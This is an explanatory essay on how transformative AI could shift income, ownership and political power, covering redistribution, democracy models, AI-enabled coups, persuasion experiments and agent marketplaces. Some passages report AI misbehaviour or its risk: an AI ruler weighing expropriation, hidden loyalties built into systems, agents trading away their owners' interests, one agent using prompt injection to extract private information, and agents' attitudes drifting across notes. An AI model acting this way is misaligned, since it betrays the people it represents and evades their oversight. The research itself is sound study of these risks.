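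Differences in saving strengthen Trammell's argument. Rich people who want to keep building companies or explore space save more than those who want little more than a comfortable life. Over time, these savers own most of the wealth, and their spending on machines dominates the economy. Imas replied that if most people had enough of what machines make, the return on capital would fall, and even the rich would have less reason to invest. Trammell's argument seems stronger for the very long run, because it requires only that a few people never feel they have enough. Imas's may matter more over the next few decades, when most spending will still come from people with ordinary tastes.

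### Ownership and redistribution

If capital's share does rise, people's incomes will depend more on what they own than on the work they can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models the most extreme version of this case. In its model, production requires both physical capital and thinking, which people or AI can supply. While AI is only a tool, people keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do all essential thinking without people, thinking becomes abundant, and what limits output is the hardware AI runs on and the machines it operates. The share of income that goes to computers, robots and other physical capital then rises towards 100%.

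Ownership of these assets is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership above 0.9. Capital can be more concentrated than labour because each person has only one brain but can own any number of data centres. The proposed remedies are universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in productive assets, and a universal basic income funded by taxing capital. Funding it by taxing wages would fail because wages would be a shrinking share of the economy.

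This conclusion assumes that every essential task can be automated. By design, the model includes little about what people prefer to buy, so it can't be used to assess Imas's point that customers may insist on a human. It does imply that countries without their own AI companies face a problem much earlier, because profits that go to foreign owners are lost to domestic citizens just as profits kept by an autonomous AI would be. A national government may struggle to tax either.

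Trammell argued for separating the choice of tax from the choice of what to hand out. He suggested that a government could use a broad tax, for example on consumption, to buy shares and give them to everyone. This avoids punishing investment in one well-known AI company. Imas noted that basic capital takes years to produce an income, so it can't help someone who loses a job next month. It also requires the government to guess which companies will do well, and a portfolio of today's AI leaders might be worthless if an obscure robotics firm overtakes them. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would work from the day it became law. But like a basic income, it leaves people dependent on whoever is in power, because a later government could withdraw it.

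How much money there would be to share is also uncertain. Patel raised what the policy researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle", where AI displaces many workers without making the country rich enough to compensate them easily. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely, because AI good enough to replace so many people should also make the economy grow fast. Imas worried more about a slow version. Telephone exchanges replaced their operators over about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work without a crisis to force a government to act. The footnote case in which compensation takes 84% of the gain shows that the messy middle can arise under plausible assumptions, with AI only moderately better than the workers it replaces and capital that is slow to grow.

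Most plans to let markets create wealth and then share it rest on the second welfare theorem. It holds that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own at the start and then letting them trade freely. *Post-AGI Economies* examines whether the theorem still holds in a "superintelligent economy", where at least one AI's abilities far exceed what the institutions in charge can check and respond to.

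Standard welfare theory takes people's preferences as given, so an AI that can shape those preferences undermines it. Suppose every citizen receives an equal portfolio of shares, and a persuasive AI assistant then talks most of them into wanting to sell at a low price. The theory counts each sale as an improvement because it is voluntary, even though ownership is no longer equal. Money may also fail to compensate people for losing some rights, such as control over their own decisions. If AI systems have interests that count, it is unclear who is entitled to a share, because these systems can copy and modify themselves.

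*Post-AGI Economies* therefore adds conditions, including protection against manipulation, stable rules on whose welfare counts, and the ability to verify that the intended outcome has occurred. When all the conditions hold, prices, transfers and rights can together deliver the chosen distribution. That result is no longer guaranteed if any condition fails, though redistribution might still work reasonably well. The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how likely or how large the failures would be. But it identifies a weakness in giving everyone capital and leaving the rest to the market, because people would have to keep their shares while trading with AI systems that understand them better than they understand themselves.

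## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they did not need?

Plans such as universal basic capital assume that a government will tax the owners of AI for everyone else's benefit. Democratic governments have redistributed income on a large scale for about a century, but throughout that time they needed most adults to work, pay taxes and sometimes fight. If machines could replace people in all these roles, politicians might have less reason to listen to the public, though how much less depends on why rulers share power.

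### Why elites share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson explain democracy as the outcome of a bargain. They divide society into a small elite, usually the rich, and a larger group of citizens who would gain from taxing the elite. In a dictatorship, the elite makes the laws. The citizens have no legal power, but they can strike, riot or try to overthrow the regime. The elite can respond with force, with concessions such as cash transfers, or by giving citizens the vote.

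Let *θ* be the elite's share of income and *µ* the share of output that a revolt would destroy. Citizens now receive 1 − *θ*. After a successful revolt the elite gets nothing and citizens divide what is left, 1 − *µ*. As a group they gain from revolt if 1 − *µ* is greater than 1 − *θ*, which is the same as

*θ* > *µ*

With national output of 100, three cases look like this:

| Elite's share (*θ*) | Share destroyed (*µ*) | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
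|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 | Yes, by far more |

In the first case the elite can try to prevent a revolt by redistributing income. Suppose the elite is a tenth of the population, everyone pays the same tax rate, and the government shares out the revenue equally. A 50% tax lifts citizens' income from 50 to 70, just enough to prevent a revolt. In the third case the rate has to be 75%. Taxes also waste some money. If a quarter of the revenue were lost, even a 100% tax would leave citizens with only 67.5, so no tax rate would prevent a revolt.

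In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, *µ* rises with the difficulty of organising a revolt as well as with the damage it would do. Organising is difficult because a successful revolt benefits everyone, including people who stayed at home, so each citizen would rather let others take the risk. Organisers often get round this by rewarding those who take part. In Vietnam, the Communists favoured collective farms but gave private plots to peasants who cooperated, and those peasants went out of their way to warn them of French soldiers.

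Cash alone may not satisfy citizens, because the elite can stop paying once the threat of revolt passes. Suppose a revolt would bring citizens 20 every year, but the conditions for one arise only one year in ten. An elite that pays them 20 in that year and nothing in the other nine gives them an average of 2 a year. Citizens who expect this will reject the cash. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes the promise of future transfers believable.

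*Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from laws and elections, from de facto power, which comes from force. It argues that citizens use a brief period of de facto power to obtain lasting de jure power.

Some history fits the view that rulers grant democratic reforms because they fear revolution. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all passed democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Their rulers may have feared being next, though democratic ideas were also crossing borders that year. Other economists put more weight on rivalry within the elite. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, for example, argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public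 services instead of patronage. If so, elites can have a reason to support democracy even when they do not fear revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that their theory explains votes for men better than votes for women. Women in most of Europe gained the vote later, as more of them took paid work and ideas about their role changed. This fits poorly with a theory based on revolt, and it gives some reason to worry that political rights depend partly on economic usefulness.

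### What AI could change in the bargain

AI could raise both *θ* and *µ*, and the outcome depends on which rises more. A fall in labour's share of income would raise *θ*, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

The effect on *µ* is harder to predict. Better surveillance makes organising harder. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. He also expects AI-generated virtual worlds to distract people from politics, though this is speculation. Owners could design data centres and robots to work only for people with the right codes, so rebels who captured them could not use them.

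Other changes would lower *µ*. Past revolutions drove away managers and engineers whose skills the new government needed. An automated factory would stay where it was, and if rebels could get control of its software, it might produce as much the day after a revolt as the day before. The 0.9 against 0.95 case therefore assumes that the elite has secured its machines almost perfectly. If AI concentrated income without giving owners that security, citizens would have more to gain from revolt than they do today.

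That wouldn't necessarily make them freer. Raising citizens' income to 70 costs the elite 20 in the first case and 60 in the third, so the elite would be willing to spend up to three times as much on repression. Inequality can also give the elite a reason to stage a coup against an existing democracy. Suppose democracy guarantees citizens 70 and leaves the elite 30, and that a coup would destroy half of all output but end redistribution. An elite that earns half of pre-tax income would end up with 25 and has no reason to try, but one that earns nine-tenths would end up with 45. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) concludes more generally that inequality makes democracy more expensive for the rich, so very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

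The condition *θ* > *µ* doesn't include citizens' work. People without jobs can still revolt, but work gives them ways to apply pressure short of that. In a general strike, owners lose whatever they can't produce without the strikers, and that loss could fall to nothing. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If citizens lost all these milder forms of pressure while the threat of revolt stayed the same, politics would probably become more violent.

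### Are AI profits like oil?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers earn more and pay more tax. The workers can demand a say in return for their taxes. A government funded by oil needs only the wells, some engineers and enough guards. Drago and Laine expect AI to put powerful states and companies everywhere in the same position as the oil-funded government.

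Drago and Laine assume that AI will replace nearly all human work, and they describe how this might happen inside large firms. In their example, by 2030 an AI system does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Companies first stop hiring juniors and later lay off the ones they have. Automation then moves up the hierarchy until only the top executives remain, and a few firms replace them too. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions or cautious investors could slow this down. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse. In another version of that model, the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages eventually recover, at which point governments would need workers again.

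Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil is only one of many differences between a country like Saudi Arabia and a country like Sweden. Using records that go back to 1800 for some countries, they checked whether each country became more autocratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. Countries generally did not, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

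Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil wealth depends on the period. In many producing countries, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that after this change, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

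If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money helps rulers who control it stay in power. This supports the intelligence curse less than it first appears to, because the countries most worried about AI are already democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. AI profits also go first to private companies, as oil profits once did, so much of their political effect depends on whether governments can capture them and which governments do.

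In another respect, the comparison with oil understates the problem. Most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes in other industries, and even the most oil-rich dictator needs human soldiers. No country has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so no historical case tests the full argument.

Oil states don't always neglect their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give theirs public jobs, cheap fuel and free health care, but little say in government. A state made rich by AI might do the same. Its citizens could live well for a long time, but a later government could withdraw these benefits, as it could any basic income.

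### Who would control the owners?

If AI profits stay with companies, those companies might become strong enough to bargain with governments as equals. Carvalho describes how this could happen in an unlikely worst case. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because they want growth and fear falling behind China. State backing lets the companies raise money cheaply, and they use it to buy power suppliers, chipmakers and firms that apply AI. Other businesses dismiss their staff and rebuild their operations around an AI supplier. They can't easily switch back, so the supplier raises its prices until it takes most of their profit, an example of what economists call the hold-up problem.

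Economic power then becomes political. Income tax revenue falls as people lose their jobs, just when more of them need welfare. The government has to turn to the AI companies for money, which gives them influence over how it is spent. The companies could also cut off a country's access to AI. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, though it would be called by owners rather than workers.

This scenario depends on the leading companies having a "moat", a lasting advantage over imitators. Carvalho thought a moat had become less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open model. If anyone can run an AI about as good as the best, no supplier can do much harm by refusing service. A few firms might still dominate the applications built on cheap models, as Google and Amazon came to dominate the internet, but they would have less power over the rest of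 the economy.

Carvalho's second argument does not depend on a moat. A medieval lord needed peasants to grow his food, along with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and owed them protection in return. Today, a family that owns a car factory needs workers and customers, and the government taxes the wages, profits and sales. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that farm its land and run its household. The family would then buy and sell little, so the government would have few transactions to tax, and the family would have no practical reason to care whether anyone else was healthy or educated.

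This scenario requires advanced robots as well as advanced AI, and owners who prefer self-sufficiency to trade. The tax problem is also smaller than the scenario implies, because governments can tax property as well as transactions, as England did when it taxed hearths and windows. A state could count robots or measure land to assess a tax, but it would have more trouble collecting it from a family with its own robot guards.

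Carvalho's main remedy is for competition regulators to look at control as well as prices. An investor who buys 51% of a $100 billion company can have it buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and have each of those buy 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls businesses valued at $300 billion in total, with a claim to only about $90 billion of that. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lottery, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These legislators would have no campaigns for lobbyists to fund, but they would often know less than elected legislators about the laws they voted on.

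In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even people who own capital will gradually lose control of it if they leave all the decisions to AI systems. Aristocrats owned much of Europe's wealth when industrialisation began, and they lost ground to the people who built and ran the factories. The example is better evidence about power than about wealth. The Duke of Westminster's family no longer helps to run Britain, but it still owns a large part of Mayfair because human judges and police continued to enforce its title. Shareholders would need similar protection from institutions that AI might also be running.

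### An AI ruler and the value of human output

If AI systems did displace their owners, everyone would face the kind of ruler in Thompson's model, which taxes people instead of ruining them if it is patient enough. His case of a single AI that people can neither punish nor flee shows how patient it must be. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything, *T* what it collects each year from a moderate tax, and *s* what it can still take each year after ruining people. Let *δ* be the value it places now on a gain next year, as a fraction of the same gain this year. It prefers the tax if

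*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the right-hand side is 60/90, or 0.67. An AI that values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's will leave people enough to keep producing. Thompson thinks this is likely, because a digital system has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

The result is worse for people if their work loses its value. Suppose they still own land and minerals worth taking, so *S* stays at 100, but their yearly output is worth so little that *T* is 5 and *s* is 1. The AI must now value next year's gains at 96% or more of this year's. Fast growth makes that harder. If the AI could invest whatever it seized and earn 30% a year, a gain next year would be worth only 1/1.3, or 77%, of the same gain now. That would be enough in the first example but not in this one, however long the AI expects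 to exist.

Thompson's defence is comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave zinc production to them, because its computing power is more useful elsewhere. This argument holds only while computing power is scarce enough to be worth saving, and only if people, who unlike machines need food, can live on what they earn. Drago and Laine relay Matthew Barnett's argument that competition from AI could push wages below what a human needs to survive.

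He also considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop. But a self-sufficient AI would have little use for their payment.

Human owners would face much the same incentives as Thompson's AI if they no longer needed anyone's work. The main difference is that most people care at least a little about others, which is all that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's epsilon-magnanimity requires.

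### Losing power slowly

Citizens could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a state has to keep the cooperation of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to consider what people want, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

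Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that encourage more of it, and AI-written news can shape what voters think of those laws.

The argument assumes, as Trammell does, that competition will push companies and states to hand over decisions even when many people object. It also assumes that voters won't manage to use their legal powers to stop this. The second assumption is more doubtful, because institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work and are unlikely to start a revolution, but rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, largely because they vote. However, workers also have reasons to support pensioners, since many have retired relatives and most expect to retire themselves, and a population in which nobody worked would have no such allies.

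Old rules can also survive in ways that benefit the powerful. Until the Reform Act of 1832, the abandoned hill of Old Sarum sent two members to Britain's Parliament, when fewer than one adult in ten could vote. A right can also exist on paper but have little effect. Acemoglu and Robinson note that Argentina's constitution granted all men the vote in 1853, but that electoral corruption prevented real democracy until reforms in 1912. Citizens in an automated economy might therefore keep their elections for decades while the results mattered less over time. The best time to protect those elections is probably while workers can still strike.

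### Seizing power with few helpers

A coup usually needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose machines could fight and govern would not need to persuade soldiers or civil servants.

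They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly have military AI systems built to obey only him. A company executive or a foreign spy could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that the government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, having outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to the most capable models.

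The third danger depends on one group having much more capable AI than the others, because groups with similar systems can detect and resist each other's coups. The first two can arise without such a gap if the military relies on one supplier or one chain of command. In all three cases, the AI must be reliable enough to replace people in dangerous and unfamiliar situations, since a robot army that failed during a coup would leave its leader worse off than having no army.

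This makes rivalry among AI owners one of the more promising protections. In Thompson's model, AIs that compete for human output take less of it. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on sympathetic or divided elites to get competition policy enforced, but he also fears that AI could give elites a common interest, so that they no longer need elections to settle their disputes.

Rivals may restrain one another without helping anyone else, as when medieval barons limited the power of kings mainly to protect themselves. For ordinary people to benefit, at least one side has to gain from their support, as parties do when they compete for votes. Rival AI owners would have a reason to seek the public's support as long as elections decided who made the laws, even if none of them needed to hire another worker.

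## Can AI make citizens and public institutions more capable?

Elections protect people only if voters can find out what their government is doing and have time to respond. Few voters read bills or attend council meetings. Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, thinks AI could do much of this work for them.

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand political choices, contest power and act effectively. He doesn't expect these tools to settle conflicts of values. He compares AI to the printing press, which made information cheap, because AI can cheaply find, analyse and explain it. He accepts that the comparison is weak in one respect, because printing spread to many towns and nobody could change a book after selling it, whereas a few companies run the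 leading AI models and can alter them remotely.

Hall divides the work into three layers. In the information layer, AI helps voters and officials understand politics. In the representation layer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act for individual citizens. The governance layer consists of rules that keep the AI and its makers accountable. None of this would make a state need its citizens' work again, so the plan depends on elections and laws remaining effective.

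### Why researchers experiment on AI agents

Much of the evidence on these layers comes from experiments, in which a researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. Researchers assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike on average. If the subjects are AI models, they can start hundreds of copies of one model from the same point and give half a different instruction. They can also rerun a whole market with different traders, which nobody can do with a real economy.

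These results come from present models, but institutions may use far stronger ones. An experiment is still informative if the cause of its result is likely to last. Arithmetic errors in one model are a poor guide to how its successors will perform. But if a model gives bad advice because newspapers have blocked access to their articles, a more capable model will face the same obstacle.

### Advice for voters

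Some evidence suggests that better information improves government. Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. AI could also give officials better information. One member of Congress told Hall that he finds Claude invaluable for outlining legislation.

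Hall's lab, Free Systems, tested how AI models advise voters in Japan. The researchers described a voter's views and asked each model which party the voter should choose. When the voter was left of centre, every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party. In an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall blamed the models' sources. Japan's major news outlets block AI models, but the Communist Party runs a century-old newspaper with an open archive.

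A stronger model might detect that its sources were one-sided and give them less weight, but it still couldn't access the blocked newspapers. The test is therefore better evidence of what causes the bias than of how large it will be in the future, since a licensing deal with one large newspaper could change that. The test also suggests an easy strategy for any party that wants AI systems to recommend it: publish a great deal and give them access to all of it.

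Even well-sourced advice can persuade as well as inform. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

In the first three experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

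| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
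| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the ten policies themselves and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool narrowed the gap slightly, but no individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

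The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

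The many factual claims that could educate a voter also make the AI persuasive, which is a problem for the information layer. A voter who asks for an explanation of a housing bill may get 37 claims in 15 minutes, with no practical way to check them. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so someone other than the user has to check their claims.

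The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect among them had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may therefore matter little unless it happens just before a vote. But people would consult Hall's adviser all the time, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations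 add up.

Stronger models will almost certainly keep their speed advantage, so AI's lead in text looks likely to last. Its effect on an election is much less clear. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, whereas in a campaign both parties would have AI, and voters might have their own. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend or a trusted local politician might be more persuasive than a champion debater, and so might anyone who can talk to voters face to face.

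### Agents that act for citizens

Hall's representation layer would give each citizen an AI delegate that could follow the school board, claim benefits the citizen had overlooked, comment on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote. Hall told Gilson that small and fairly extreme groups often capture local meetings and primary elections because most people are too busy to take part. Delegates could reduce that imbalance if busy people have them too.

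Personal AI agents can already help citizens with small tasks involving government. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a user of such agents says one of them alerted him that he had put the wrong project number in an email to his town about a permit. The agent had also drafted a correction. An error like this is easy to confirm, but a busy person would find it much harder to tell whether a delegate had represented their views at a three-hour meeting.

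One Free Systems experiment tested whether an agent's attitudes change as it works. Some agents got repetitive, thankless tasks, while others got praise and better feedback and didn't have to repeat their work. The overworked agents became more critical of American capitalism and sounded like disgruntled workers on Reddit, whose posts are part of models' training data. The agents also wrote notes for their successors, and the attitudes carried over to agents that read the notes.

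Hall thinks the agents complained because a long run of dull work resembles the situations in which people post similar complaints, and the model continues in the same voice. He doesn't think they resented anything. The experiment's groups differed in both repetition and praise, so it is hard to know which one mattered. The experiment also measured only the attitudes the agents expressed, and Hall says the lab has yet to test whether a change in attitude affects their work, for example by slanting a news summary.

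Companies could probably train this reaction out of their next models. The more general problem of drift may last longer, because a delegate that works for years will accumulate far more notes than one in a short test. Checking its views only on the first day won't be enough. The experiment can't show how large the drift would become, or whether it would favour one political side.

People may also try to mislead delegates. In another test, Hall had AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them, and whoever writes a proposal wants it to pass. Stronger models may be harder to fool, but the people drafting proposals will have stronger models too. Hall argues for more trials of this kind, where mistakes do little harm, before anyone relies on delegates in public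 elections. Shareholder votes may not stay low-stakes for long, since JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote on $7 trillion of client assets.

### What happens when agents bargain with each other

A delegate would often have to negotiate. A tenant's agent might dispute a repair bill with the landlord's agent, or a claimant's agent might argue with a benefits office's agent. Anthropic has run two small markets to see how such negotiations might go.

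The first was Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in December 2025. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that 69 employees in San Francisco each got $100 to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they liked to negotiate. Claude agents then traded for them without human involvement, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

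Anthropic ran four versions of the market, though goods changed hands in only one. In two versions, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, some agents used the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents completed more deals on average and got better prices. Those with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice that they had done worse.

In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After each employee had a short chat about their tastes, Claude agents traded the books to find each person one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that the company could see how well the agents understood their tastes.

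Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair Anthropic checked whether the agent and its owner preferred the same book. They agreed on 61%, or about 27 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but that level of agreement is a weak basis for representing someone. The company found that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners. A political delegate would need to know much more, since few people have ranked their views on zoning, school budgets and policing.

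The company then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book their owner liked less so that everyone would get a book.

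Most colleagues would probably approve of that in a book swap, but they might object if an agent gave up part of their salary so that everyone at the company got a raise. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while also aiming for a fair result, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its owner and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

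Having a better agent should remain an advantage as models improve. When two agents haggle over the price of one item, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, so relative skill matters however capable both become. Better agents could still help both sides by finding mutually beneficial trades that people would miss. But if wealthy people and large companies can buy the best agents, giving everyone else a basic one won't make the bargaining equal.

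All the traders in both markets worked for Anthropic, all the agents were versions of Claude, and the stakes were a few dollars or a book, so neither market can show how agents behave among strangers with something to gain from cheating. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and leases, and saw tactics that Anthropic's employees had little reason to use. One agent tried to get its opponent to reveal private information through prompt injection, inserting text meant to trick another AI into following new instructions.

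A larger market also creates risks that don't exist in an office market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight, and warn of greater inequality and of failures that spread across the economy. A market with a few dozen traders can fail without harming anyone outside it, so its success is weak evidence that a national market would be stable.

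### Who would make the rules?

Hall's governance layer is about who controls the system. He also imagines agents that propose laws and negotiate amendments for their owners. When he gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves, they did almost nothing except expand their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000.

Other agents have since organised themselves far better. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided up the work in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and how 10,000 later worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, so Hall's result may already be out of date as a measure of how well agents coordinate. But it is more relevant to politics than those successes because his agents, unlike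 OpenAI's, wanted different things, and legislatures exist mainly to deal with such disagreements.

Even AI agents that govern well would run on somebody else's computers, so their supplier would gain power over the people they advise. Suppose ten million people vote in an election and three million of them consult the same AI. If a slight tilt in its answers, without any obvious lies, moves one in fifty of them from one party to its rival, 60,000 votes switch and the gap between the parties shifts by 120,000. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models can be used to promote. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

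Hall, who has advised Meta for pay, asks what would happen if a citizen told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built its model. He wants companies that supply agents to have something like a lawyer's duty to their users, along with technical checks that would reveal when an agent had served the company instead of its user. He also calls for a separation of powers. At present, a company such as Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document that sets out its AI's values, and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

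Companies have little reason to accept such limits. Hall suggests that a company could agree to give outside reviewers the power to halt its work, on condition that its competitors did the same, much as countries do in arms control. Pressure to agree could come from governments, customers or the public, but he concedes that none of these is strong enough alone. He proposes making them reinforce one another, and starting before AI becomes more powerful. His plan is partly circular, because citizens and governments would have to restrain AI companies before having the trustworthy AI that is supposed to make them more capable.

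A duty of loyalty would also miss some of the bias. A check for disloyalty would have found nothing wrong with the models in the Japanese test, because they didn't disobey anyone or promote their makers' interests. Competition between suppliers wouldn't have helped either, because a left-leaning voter who asked several models would have received the same recommendation from all of them.

Rivalry could even make disputes harder to resolve. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes the most likely outcome as a handful of platforms that each tightly control their own agents, with no authority able to settle conflicts between them. If a citizen's agent and a public agency's agent ran on different platforms and together reached a harmful decision, each supplier could blame the other. The citizen would still need a court or an official with the power to reverse the decision.

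## What do AI companies' usage records show that public statistics do not?

AI companies record what people ask their systems to do and can therefore detect a new use within days. Governments learn about work mainly from surveys and tax or payroll records, which arrive later and contain little about AI. Any forecast of AI's effect on wages or political power has to start from how people use it now, which the companies know far more about than any statistics office. The companies' records show which tasks people use AI for and how much of each task they hand over, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result.

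### How Anthropic builds its Economic Index

Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, with each edition based on a sample of conversations. The sample for the March 2026 edition covered 5 to 12 February, and The Decoder puts it at one million conversations. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled a small share of conversations every day instead of sampling from a single week.

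According to the Index's January 2026 edition, Claude answers set questions about each anonymised transcript in the sample, such as whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether it succeeded. People don't read the conversations, which protects privacy, and using Claude makes it practical to classify millions of them. But Claude is also grading its own work. If it overrates its success at legal research, for example, the Index will overstate what AI can do for lawyers.

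The system then matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do, and assigns it to the occupation that usually performs that task. A request to fix a computer program is counted as programmers' work even if a biologist sent it. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic ran in 2026, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for tasks that other occupations usually perform.

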